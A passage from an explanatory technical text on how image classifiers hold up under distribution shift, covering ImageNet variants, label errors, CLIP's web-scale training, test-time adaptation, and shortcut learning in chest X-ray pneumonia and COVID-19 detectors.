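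No method can correctly predict accuracy from unlabelled images under every shift, because images alone don't determine their labels. If two hospitals had identical images but labelled them by different rules, every method would predict the same accuracy for both, even though the actual accuracies could differ.

### Distortions that defeat people too

The severity levels of ImageNet-C are settings in a program, and the same level of blur and of fog need not be equally hard for a person. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measured difficulty by human accuracy instead. They used an existing dataset in which people sorted distorted images into 16 categories, under 65 combinations of distortion and strength. The difficulty score is

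Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images

In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did not do significantly better than guessing. If an image has a right answer only when careful people would agree on it, a classifier makes no real mistakes on these images, but an average over all severities would still count errors on them. Xu and colleagues leave the most extreme conditions out of their comparison.

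They then looked at whether models and people misclassify the same images and give the same wrong answers. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often at least as accurate. Under severe distortion, the transformers' mistakes were more human-like. Models trained on both images and text made the most consistently human-like mistakes, but no model matched people's mistakes as closely as people matched each other's. Two classifiers with the same score on a distorted test set may therefore fail on quite different images.

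### Building rotation into the network

A rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a designer can build this fact into the network instead of relying on training to teach it. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, modified ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so that rotating the image by 90 degrees only rearranges its internal features in a fixed way. Trained from scratch on nine datasets, the modified network beat the original by an average of 10.26 points with a sixth of the weights. Adding rotated copies to the original network's training images lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points.

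The advantage shrank by 9.72 points for each tenfold increase in training images, a rate at which it would reach zero at about 267,000 images. After pre-training on ImageNet, the modified network was 2.84 points worse than the original.

Hölzl and colleagues also report that the modified network kept its lead under three natural shifts. Comparing the leads shows how much of this is robustness:

| Training set → shifted set | Lead on the training distribution | Lead on the shifted set |
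| --- | --- | --- |
| Pets → another set of dogs | 15.22 | 15.26 |
| Tumour patches → Camelyon17 | 1.84 | 2.25 |
| Scenes → another set of scenes | 2.74 | 1.49 |

The leads are similar before and after the shift, roughly as expected if the modified network had moved along the line. So these results support the claim that built-in symmetry helps when data is scarce, but provide little evidence of effective robustness.

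### Current scores and faulty labels

Volkov and colleagues tagged toys, drawings and other renditions among ImageNet's own validation images. On the 410 tagged images with a single label, EfficientNetV2 was 9.8 points less accurate than on single-label images overall. The gap was 4.2 points for EVA-02, 3.8 for SigLIP2-g and 2.3 for GPT-5.4. With so few images, sampling error alone could explain GPT-5.4's gap, but not EfficientNetV2's.

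They also ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g on the derived test sets to look for wrong labels. They chose these two because the models' mistakes are largely unrelated, so an answer both give is probably right. The table shows how often such an answer contradicts the label in each set, and how often it contradicts ImageNet's corrected labels for the same classes.

| Test set | Images on which both agree | Contradicted labels | Same figure on corrected ImageNet | Ratio | Estimated wrong labels |
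| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 6,801 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 2.4 | 436 |
| ImageNet-A | 3,541 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 5.8 | 433 |
| ImageNet-R | 22,622 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 1.7 | 456 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 33,120 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2.8 | 2,861 |
| ObjectNet | 11,916 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 1.7 | 436 |

These counts also set a minimum for current accuracy. Both models match the label on 40% of ImageNet-A, 56% of ImageNet-Sketch, 58% of ObjectNet and 72% of ImageNet-R, and each may also be right on images where they disagree.

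Volkov and colleagues conclude that the derived sets contain label errors at 1.7 to 5.8 times the ImageNet rate. The ratios don't quite measure that, because ImageNet's figure uses corrected labels and so mostly counts mistakes that the two models share, while the other figures mix shared mistakes with wrong labels. The ratios also aren't comparable with the 12% of ImageNet's original labels that the same team found to be wrong. The last column is meant as a lower bound and assumes that the models share mistakes no more often on the derived sets than on ImageNet. This assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose creators chose images that were hard to classify.

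However, selecting images that a network fails on also collects mislabeled ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate photographs have wrong labels, and a network's predictions differ from the labels of 240, including those 20. Keeping only those 240 raises the share of wrong labels from 2% to about 8%, unless people then find and remove the mislabeled photographs.

Wrong labels make up an estimated 5.8% of ImageNet-A, 5.6% of ImageNet-Sketch, 2.3% of ObjectNet and 1.5% of ImageNet-R. If these estimates are about right, wrong labels could add at most that many percentage points to a network's measured drop in accuracy on each test set. For ObjectNet, Taori and colleagues cite an earlier check by Borji, who found label problems but still a substantial drop after allowing for them.

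Label errors change effective robustness even less. If a share e of the labels is wrong and no network predicts those wrong labels, every shifted accuracy and the baseline β are multiplied by 1 − e. With e at 5.8%, a true effective robustness of 2 points would be measured as about 1.9.

ImageNet-C differs because it reuses the validation images and their labels. The 6,036 wrong labels that Volkov's team found each appear 75 times in it, on about 450,000 images. If a network always gives a valid answer, these errors lower its clean and corrupted scores equally, so they don't affect the drop between the two. They do affect the drop for a network like EVA-02, which gets part of its clean score by reproducing wrong labels. If fog in the images made it stop reproducing them, its measured accuracy would fall even where its new answers were correct.

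## CLIP and training on web-scale data

In 2020 the best training methods raised effective robustness on natural shifts by only about two points. A year later OpenAI released CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which kept far more of its accuracy on the shifted test sets than networks trained on ImageNet did. CLIP learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text, without class labels. Researchers have since argued about whether it can recognise objects in unfamiliar kinds of image or whether its training data included those kinds.

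### Matching images with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), and a text encoder turns a caption t into a list g(t) of the same length. The score of a pair is

s(x, t) = cos(f(x), g(t)) / γ

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The temperature γ is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights.

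Each training step uses a batch of N images with their captions. The encoders score all N² pairings, of which only N are right. If sᵢⱼ is the score of image i with caption j, the contrastive loss is

−(1/2N) Σᵢ { ln [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)] + ln [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ)] }

The first logarithm gives the cross-entropy for picking the right caption for image i from the batch, and the second gives it for picking the right image for caption i. Suppose a batch holds only a frog photograph and a ship photograph, and the frog photograph scores 3 with its own caption and 1 with the ship's. The right caption gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e), or 0.88, and the loss for that choice is 0.13. According to OpenAI's 2021 announcement *CLIP*, the model had to pick from 32,768 text snippets, so random guessing would give a loss of ln 32,768, or 10.4. A batch of that size contains many pictures of dogs, so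 recognising a dog isn't enough to find the right caption. The breed, the setting and the style of the picture also help.

With unlimited data and flexible enough encoders, the loss is lowest when

s(x, t) = ln [P(x, t) / (P(x) P(t))] + constant

where P is the distribution of image–text pairs on the web. The score then measures how much more often an image and a caption occur together than they would if someone paired them at random. As with ordinary cross-entropy, the result says nothing about images that the training distribution never produces.

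### Classifying with class names

To use CLIP as a classifier, an engineer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and encodes it once. The probability of class k for image x is exp(s(x, tₖ)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. With γ = 0.01, a cosine of 0.27 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog" makes "cat" e², or about 7.4, times as probable. This method is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

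CLIP's answers depend on which class names the engineer lists. When OpenAI gave CLIP a set of race labels and a few offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", the model classified about 32.3% of the images of people aged 0 to 20 under the offensive terms. Adding the class "child" cut this to about 8.7% with the same weights and images.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

OpenAI said that zero-shot CLIP matched the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet. For the set-by-set comparison, OpenAI used ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy. These are the accuracies in per cent:

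| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

Because the two models are equally accurate on ImageNet, the last column is roughly CLIP's effective robustness. The figure for ImageNet-A is inflated because that dataset consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-101 makes many of the same mistakes. The images in the sketch dataset and ObjectNet were not selected this way.

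Label errors may also slightly exaggerate CLIP's advantage, because networks trained on ImageNet get some of their standard accuracy by reproducing those errors. Correcting the labels raised SigLIP2-g's accuracy by about one point more than EfficientNetV2's. A bias of that size matters for CLIP's 5.8-point lead on ImageNetV2 but hardly at all for its 35-point lead on sketches.

OpenAI conjectured that benchmark scores overstate real performance because engineers optimise networks only for the benchmark. To test this, its researchers fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other test sets didn't improve.

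### Captions or images?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, set out to separate five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions, the prompts and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had already made the number of images an unlikely cause, since training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness.

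To test the effect of the captions, the team needed images with both captions and class labels. They traced ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The text contained the class name for 94% of these images. They then trained a ResNet-50 on the images twice, once with the captions and CLIP's loss and once with the labels and cross-entropy.

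The model trained with captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the one trained with labels scored 48.7%, but on most of the shifted sets both lay close to the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift. Both were much less robust than OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

The second experiment kept the broader images but removed the language model. Fang and colleagues used YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million Flickr photographs with English text. They first trained a network on the photographs alone, using SimCLR, a method that matches two altered versions of the same image. They then searched the text for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images that matched exactly one class, and trained the network on those as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8%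 on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the images and captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two had similar effective robustness, higher than that of networks trained on ImageNet.

Contrastive training on ImageNet images brought little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred trials, Fang's team found that the apparent gains from some prompt wordings came entirely from lower standard accuracy, and that mixing in random answers had the same effect. For example, if ResNet-101 answered at random on half of all images, its accuracy would fall to about 38.1% on ImageNet and 32.2% on ImageNetV2. An ordinary network with 38.1% on ImageNet would be expected to score about 26% on ImageNetV2, so the half-random classifier would appear to have 6 points of effective robustness.

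That leaves the make-up of the training images as the main cause. Captions still matter indirectly, because they let researchers train on web images that nobody has labelled. But Fang and colleagues compared whole datasets, and calling the better one "more diverse" doesn't identify which of its images account for the improvement.

### Had the test images become training images?

CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the web, which may have included pictures very much like those in the test sets. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether this explains why CLIP generalises better than networks trained on ImageNet. OpenAI has kept its training data private, so they trained their own CLIP models on LAION, a public collection of web images with text, after removing the images that resembled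 the test images more closely than ImageNet's training images do. Accuracy fell only a little, and the models still generalised far better than ImageNet networks of equal standard accuracy, so high similarity to the test sets can't be the whole explanation.

A year later, the team removed drawings, paintings and other renditions from CLIP's training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) introduces two datasets, LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. The team trained one CLIP model on LAION-Natural alone and compared it with models trained on equally many images, some of them renditions. One of these models was trained on a random sample of LAION-200M, a larger part of the collection, in which an estimated 7.9% to 13.9% of images were renditions. For others, the team replaced a few million photographs in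 LAION-Natural with renditions.

CLIP did significantly worse on renditions when its training data contained none, at every dataset size tested. In each comparison, the training sets with and without renditions were the same size, so the number of images can't explain the drop.

The two results are compatible because the experiments removed different things. LAION-200M contains an estimated 16 to 28 million renditions, so deleting those most similar to particular test sketches leaves many others, including sketches of the same animals. The 2023 result shows that CLIP can classify a sketch without having trained on a near-copy of it, while the 2024 result shows that its accuracy still depends on having trained on renditions of some kind.

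ImageNet-Sketch therefore tests a network trained on ImageNet under distribution shift, but it mostly tests CLIP on one part of its training distribution. Effective robustness doesn't reflect this difference, because it always measures the shift from ImageNet, whatever the model was trained on.

### Animals on the wrong background

Web data also reflects regularities in the world. Polar bears mostly appear on snow in captioned web images, just as they do in ImageNet, and the snow helps a network pick the right caption from a batch of thousands.

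CounterAnimal tests this with two groups of animal photographs. One group shows animals against backgrounds common for them, where CLIP usually recognises them, such as polar bears on snow. The other shows them against less common backgrounds, where CLIP does worse, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models of various sizes were less accurate on the second group. Networks trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy, which reverses the usual ranking.

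The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks because the creators used a CLIP model's accuracy to choose the backgrounds, and this kind of selection biases the comparison, as it does for ImageNet-A. The results still show that CLIP relies on backgrounds, and training on a larger collection with the same correlations would not fix that.

Wrong labels are too rare to explain a large drop. Volkov and colleagues estimate from the answers on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agree that at least 293 of the 13,334 labels (2.2%) are wrong. Both models match the label on about 75% of the images, so these recent models are at least that accurate over the two groups together.

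### What fine-tuning costs

Engineers often fine-tune CLIP, which means they continue its training on labelled images of the classes they care about. Andreassen and colleagues (2021, cited in Fang et al.) found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

Part of this fall occurs because effective robustness is measured against the accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 86% and leaves its accuracy on a shifted set unchanged. For a shift like ImageNetV2, the expected accuracy rises from about 64.5% to 77%, so the model loses about 12.5 points of effective robustness. OpenAI's linear classifier behaved roughly like this.

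Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs can also make a network worse at classifying drawings, because the loss doesn't penalise errors on them. If some of the weights used to recognise a drawn frog also help separate two breeds of dog in photographs, training will adjust them for the dogs, even if the frog becomes harder to recognise. The YFCC experiment suggests that the narrow range of images causes this, rather than the use of class labels in itself. Fang's network was also trained as an ordinary classifier in its last stage, but on images from the same broad collection, and its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

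A simple remedy is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after

Wortsman and colleagues proposed this in 2021 and found that intermediate values of α could keep most of the gain on ImageNet and do better on the shifted sets than the fine-tuned model. If a model's scores depend linearly on its weights, averaging the weights averages the scores. For example, on a drawing of a frog, the original model might score "frog" 2 points above "lizard", while the fine-tuned model scores "lizard" 1 point above "frog". On a photograph of a dog, the original might score the wrong breed 1 point above the right one, while the fine-tuned model scores the right breed 3 points above the wrong one. With α = 0.5, the averaged model classifies both images correctly, by margins of 0.5 and 1.

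The example works because each model is more confident where it is right. Real networks are not linear, and averaging the weights of two unrelated ones would usually produce a network that classifies poorly. But fine-tuning tends to leave the weights close enough to their starting point for averaging to work.

### Adapting CLIP to the images it meets

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model's answers during use, without labels. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 20 such methods on one medium-sized CLIP model. TPT, for example, makes many altered copies of each test image, keeps those on which CLIP is most confident, and tunes the prompt to make the average prediction more decisive. TPS instead shifts the vectors that represent the classes. ZERO leaves the model unchanged and takes a vote among its predictions for the confident copies.

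| Method | ImageNet | Average of four natural shifts | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 66.72 | 57.20 | 25.51 |
| TPT | 68.85 | 59.91 | 25.55 |
| TPS | 70.29 | 63.01 | 27.43 |
| ZERO | 68.94 | 60.93 | 22.95 |
| BATCLIP, which adapts encoder or normalisation weights | 66.92 | 57.46 | 30.91 |
| BCA, which updates its estimates of each class | 68.14 | 57.56 | 3.93 |

TPS did best on the natural shifts (ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch), where it gained 5.8 points, but it also gained 3.6 points on ImageNet. The drop from ImageNet to the shifted sets shrank only from 9.5 to 7.3 points, so more than half of the gain is not specific to the shifted sets.

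Huang and colleagues found that the extra copies of the image mattered more than heavy tuning. In one test, using twenty tuning steps per image instead of one raised TPT's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.1% but took 15 times as long. Adding copies while keeping a single step raised accuracy by 3.8 points. ZERO's lead over TPT on the natural shifts is also consistent with this finding, since ZERO does no tuning.

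No method was best everywhere. BATCLIP led on corrupted images but barely helped on the natural shifts, while BCA's accuracy on corrupted images fell to under 4%. Learning from a model's own predictions is clearly risky when most of them are wrong, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C was only 25.5% before adaptation. CLIP's robustness is therefore uneven, since it copes well with paintings but can fail on blurred or noisy photographs.

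### Multimodal language models as classifiers

Multimodal language models are also trained on very broad data, but their classification accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on how the question is asked. Earlier studies disagreed about whether such models match CLIP-like ones, and Kisel and colleagues trace much of the conflict to the form of the question. Four-way multiple choice inflates accuracy, and replacing random wrong options with easily confused classes lowers it by 10% to 15%. Even with all 1,000 classes in the prompt, models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on the list. Qwen3-VL scored 71.4% on corrected labels when those answers were counted as wrong, and 74.4% when each was mapped to the nearest class name. With no list in the prompt, it scored 76.7%.

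The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on images with a single label. It uses the tags that Volkov's team gave to renditions and to objects identifiable only by reading text. The last two columns show the change from the first column.

| Model | All (31,448 images) | Renditions (410) | Change, renditions | Change, text needed (284) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL | 75.97 | 74.63 | −1.3 | +15.6 |
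| GPT-5.4 | 77.86 | 75.61 | −2.3 | +9.5 |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.69 | 85.85 | −3.8 | +6.4 |
| EVA-02 | 91.52 | 87.32 | −4.2 | +3.9 |
| DINOv3 | 88.97 | 81.71 | −7.3 | +1.2 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.78 | 79.02 | −9.8 | −6.7 |

The language models lose the least accuracy on renditions, but GPT-5.4 still gets more of them wrong than EfficientNetV2 does. GPT-5.4's accuracy is low partly because it has to answer in free text, so its smaller drop still counts in its favour.

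Volkov and colleagues suggest that language supervision helps models generalise to stylised images. This is easy to believe for images that contain text, since a model that has learned to read can use the word "espresso" on a cup. For renditions, broader training images explain the small drops in accuracy at least as well as language supervision does. The models in the table differ in their training images as well as in their use of language, and when Fang's team held the images fixed, language made no difference to robustness.

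DINOv3 complicates that explanation. It learned its features from a huge number of unlabelled images, presumably including plenty of drawings, and still lost 7.3 points. This may be because of how it classifies. In one set-up that Kisel's team tested, DINOv3 gives each image the label of the most similar ImageNet training images, nearly all of which are photographs. In another, it compares the image with class names, as CLIP does. On the 1,894 single-label images whose old label the annotators had rejected, the version using class names scored 36.0%, while the version using ImageNet's images scored 27.1% despite having a larger network. Broad features may therefore help less when the classification step depends on a narrow dataset.

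### A smaller gap or a wider boundary

One argument that broader data closes the gap is that users want correct answers on drawings and photos taken from odd angles, and CLIP gives many more of them than earlier networks did. CLIP wasn't built for the test sets that contain such images, and it keeps its lead when the training images most similar to them are removed. More training also continues to help. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (Cherti, 2023) fitted curves to the errors of CLIP models of different sizes. On the shallower curves, ten times as much computation cuts the average error on five shifted test sets by about 26%, and the error on ImageNet by 22%.

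Those who think that web-scale training only extends the range of images a model can classify can cite CLIP's errors outside that range. OpenAI wrote that CLIP generalises poorly to images its training data didn't cover, and gave handwritten digits as an example. Zero-shot CLIP reads 88% of the MNIST digits correctly, against 99.75% for people. It did barely better than chance when counting objects or judging the distance to the nearest car. The 2024 experiment supports this view most directly, because it deliberately narrowed what the training data covered, and accuracy on renditions fell.

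The evidence favours the second view of why CLIP does well. But models can still do much better than chance outside the boundary. A score of 88% on digits is far above the 10% expected from guessing, and even ResNet-101 names a quarter of the sketches correctly after training almost entirely on photographs. The reason for CLIP's success hardly matters for sorting web images, since nearly all of them lie inside the boundary, but it matters a great deal for a new medical scanner or a factory camera, because the web has few similar images and the scaling curves may not hold for them. Even on the five familiar sets, halving the error at the rate above would take about 200 times as much computation.

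Outsiders can't easily tell how well the newest models generalize beyond their training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can count the drawings in GPT-5.4's training data or retrain the model without them, so a small drop in accuracy on ImageNet's 410 renditions could reflect either transfer from photographs or training on many drawings.

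## Chest X-ray classifiers that rely on signs of the hospital

Engineers usually train a classifier for medical images at one or two hospitals and hope to use it at others. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether this works in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. One network, trained on X-rays from two hospitals, scored very well on new X-rays from the same two. Much of that score could have come from recognising which hospital had taken each image.

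### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The team collected 158,323 X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from a patient-care network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. At both NIH and Mount Sinai, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, but the Mount Sinai program counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

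A network that always answers "no pneumonia" would be right on nearly 99% of the NIH images, so accuracy is a poor measure here. Zech and colleagues mainly used the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the AUCs on patients whose images the networks had not trained on:

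| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both, pooled | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On each hospital's images, the network trained at that hospital had a higher AUC than the network trained at the other, by 0.033 at NIH and 0.107 at Mount Sinai. A network trained on both hospitals' images had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's images.

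The extra AUC comes from pairs of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, taken at different hospitals. In the pooled test set, about 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would order 0.92 × 0.80, or 74%, of the pairs correctly. In another 25% of the pairs, both images come from the same hospital. These count as ties and earn half credit, so the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and got 0.861.

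The fall in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore a little misleading, because 0.815 is as good as the joint network's AUC within Mount Sinai. The table is strong evidence that differences between the hospitals inflated the pooled score, but it doesn't establish that the network was worse at reading X-rays from other hospitals.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.59% of Indiana's. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Its style varies between hospitals. Cropping out the token would have done little to prevent this, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95%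 certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or image compression may leave traces throughout the image.

Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. A network could tell without error whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the inpatient wards, where the pneumonia rate was 41.1%, or the emergency department, where it was 32.8%. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

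### Why average loss favours the hospital marker

Suppose that hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of training images, and that 40% of A's and 2% of B's show pneumonia. A network that ignores the images does best by giving each one a probability of 0.21, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.514. A network that uses only the hospital marker gives 0.40 to A's images and 0.02 to B's, which lowers the loss to 0.386. It has cut the loss by a quarter without any information from the lungs. (Both networks still answer "no pneumonia" every time, so the training error stays at 21%.)

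Here is what happens to the two losses if the pneumonia rates change after training:

| Rate at A | Rate at B | Loss, ignoring the image | Loss, using only the marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 2% | 0.514 | 0.386 |
| 33% | 9% | 0.514 | 0.508 |
| 21% | 21% | 0.514 | 0.717 |
| 2% | 40% | 0.514 | 1.048 |

The advantage nearly disappears when the rates move to 33% and 9%. If the rates become equal, the network's use of the marker makes its predictions worse, because it still assigns patients at B a very high probability of being healthy.

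A real network can use the lungs as well, but that doesn't make it ignore the marker. Suppose that certain shadows in the lungs are r times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it, at both hospitals. The correct odds of pneumonia are then

odds = r × rate / (1 − rate)

With r = 10, the odds are 6.7 to 1 at hospital A (a probability of 87%) and 0.2 to 1 at hospital B (17%). The network with the lowest loss therefore gives opposite answers for identical lungs. If the shadows were conclusive, with r in the thousands, the hospital would hardly matter, so the marker has the most influence on difficult images.

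Zech and colleagues tested this mechanism by varying the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%. The third column below shows the AUC from predicting pneumonia using only the hospital, which can be calculated from the rates.

| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
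| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored at the same two hospitals and the lower it scored in Indiana. The balanced network scored lowest at the two hospitals and highest in Indiana, so choosing among the five by test error at the two hospitals would favour networks that did worse in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia and the AUCs have margins of about 0.09 to 0.10 either way. I would not put much weight on any single difference in the last column, but all four unbalanced networks scored below the balanced one.

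### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built detectors in the same way and examined what those detectors relied on (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

Their first dataset copied those of the earlier teams. Its COVID-19 images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. Nearly all the negative images came from the NIH's 112,120 X-rays, which date from 1992 to 2015 and so can't show the disease. Almost any difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the image, therefore predicted the label. For the second dataset, the team tried to avoid this by taking both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain. The 96,270 negative images came from one hospital,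 and the 1,596 positive images came from several.

DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the second. For networks trained on the second dataset, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when they were tested on the first, so taking the images from one region hadn't solved the problem. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the team worked, announced that accuracy had fallen by half. More exactly, the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing, because 0.76 is roughly halfway between 0.5, the AUC of guessing, and 0.992.

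Blur or unfamiliar contrast can also worsen the performance of a network that uses only the lungs, so a drop like this doesn't prove that a network relied on the wrong features. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and the gap remained when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a separate study of COVID-19 X-rays, found a similar gap but had too few data sources to determine the cause.

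Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer, often highlighted the left–right markers, the corners and the diaphragm as well as the lungs. DeGrave's team got more direct evidence by altering the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to roughly even, and its odds for the positive image fell from about 22,000 to 1 to 79 to 1. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold, although the probability stayed below 1%.

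These striking changes come from only a handful of images. The networks also used some real signs of disease. A second kind of network, trained to make negative X-rays look positive, made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does, and also changed the markers and the borders.

A popular remedy is to train the network to use only features that don't reveal an image's source. This can't work on data like the first dataset, where the source determines the label, because removing everything that reveals the source also removes everything that reveals the disease. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing training images the same way as the hospitals that will use the network, and giving the network a more specific task, such as grading how much of the lung is affected.

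### Shortcut learning and texture

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such failures shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test images from the training distribution but fails when the distribution changes. A rule that only memorises the training images doesn't count, because it already fails on ordinary test images.

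The simplest example in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller, so the network could have classified the images by shape, position or the number of white pixels, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

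Cross-entropy adds to the problem because networks trained with it tend to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. If position already gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the loss on that image is only about 0.01, and learning the shape can't reduce it by more than that.

Networks trained on ImageNet similarly rely on texture. In 2018 *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, compared how much people and networks use shape and texture to classify images. The team used a program that repaints one image in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted them into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of a ResNet-50's.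 AlexNet was the closest to people of the four main networks, at 42.9%.

An image with a cat's shape and an elephant's skin texture has no obviously right label, and the instructions to the human participants said so. The experiment measures which cue a classifier uses, so it doesn't by itself show that the networks are wrong. But texture is little help in classifying silhouettes and line drawings, and the networks did much worse than people on both. Texture works well on ImageNet, where a network that could use only patches of 9×9 pixels, far too small to contain an animal's outline, still had a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%.

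The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The small-patch network reached only 10.0% on these pictures, even after training on them. A ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0% and classified by shape in 81% of the images where shape and texture conflicted. It was also more robust to nearly every distortion the team tried, except blur. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 60.18%, against 76.13% for normal training. Training on both kinds of image and finishing on the ordinary ones gave 76.72%. The architecture could therefore learn shape, but the usual training images did little to require it.

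### Equal test scores, different behaviour

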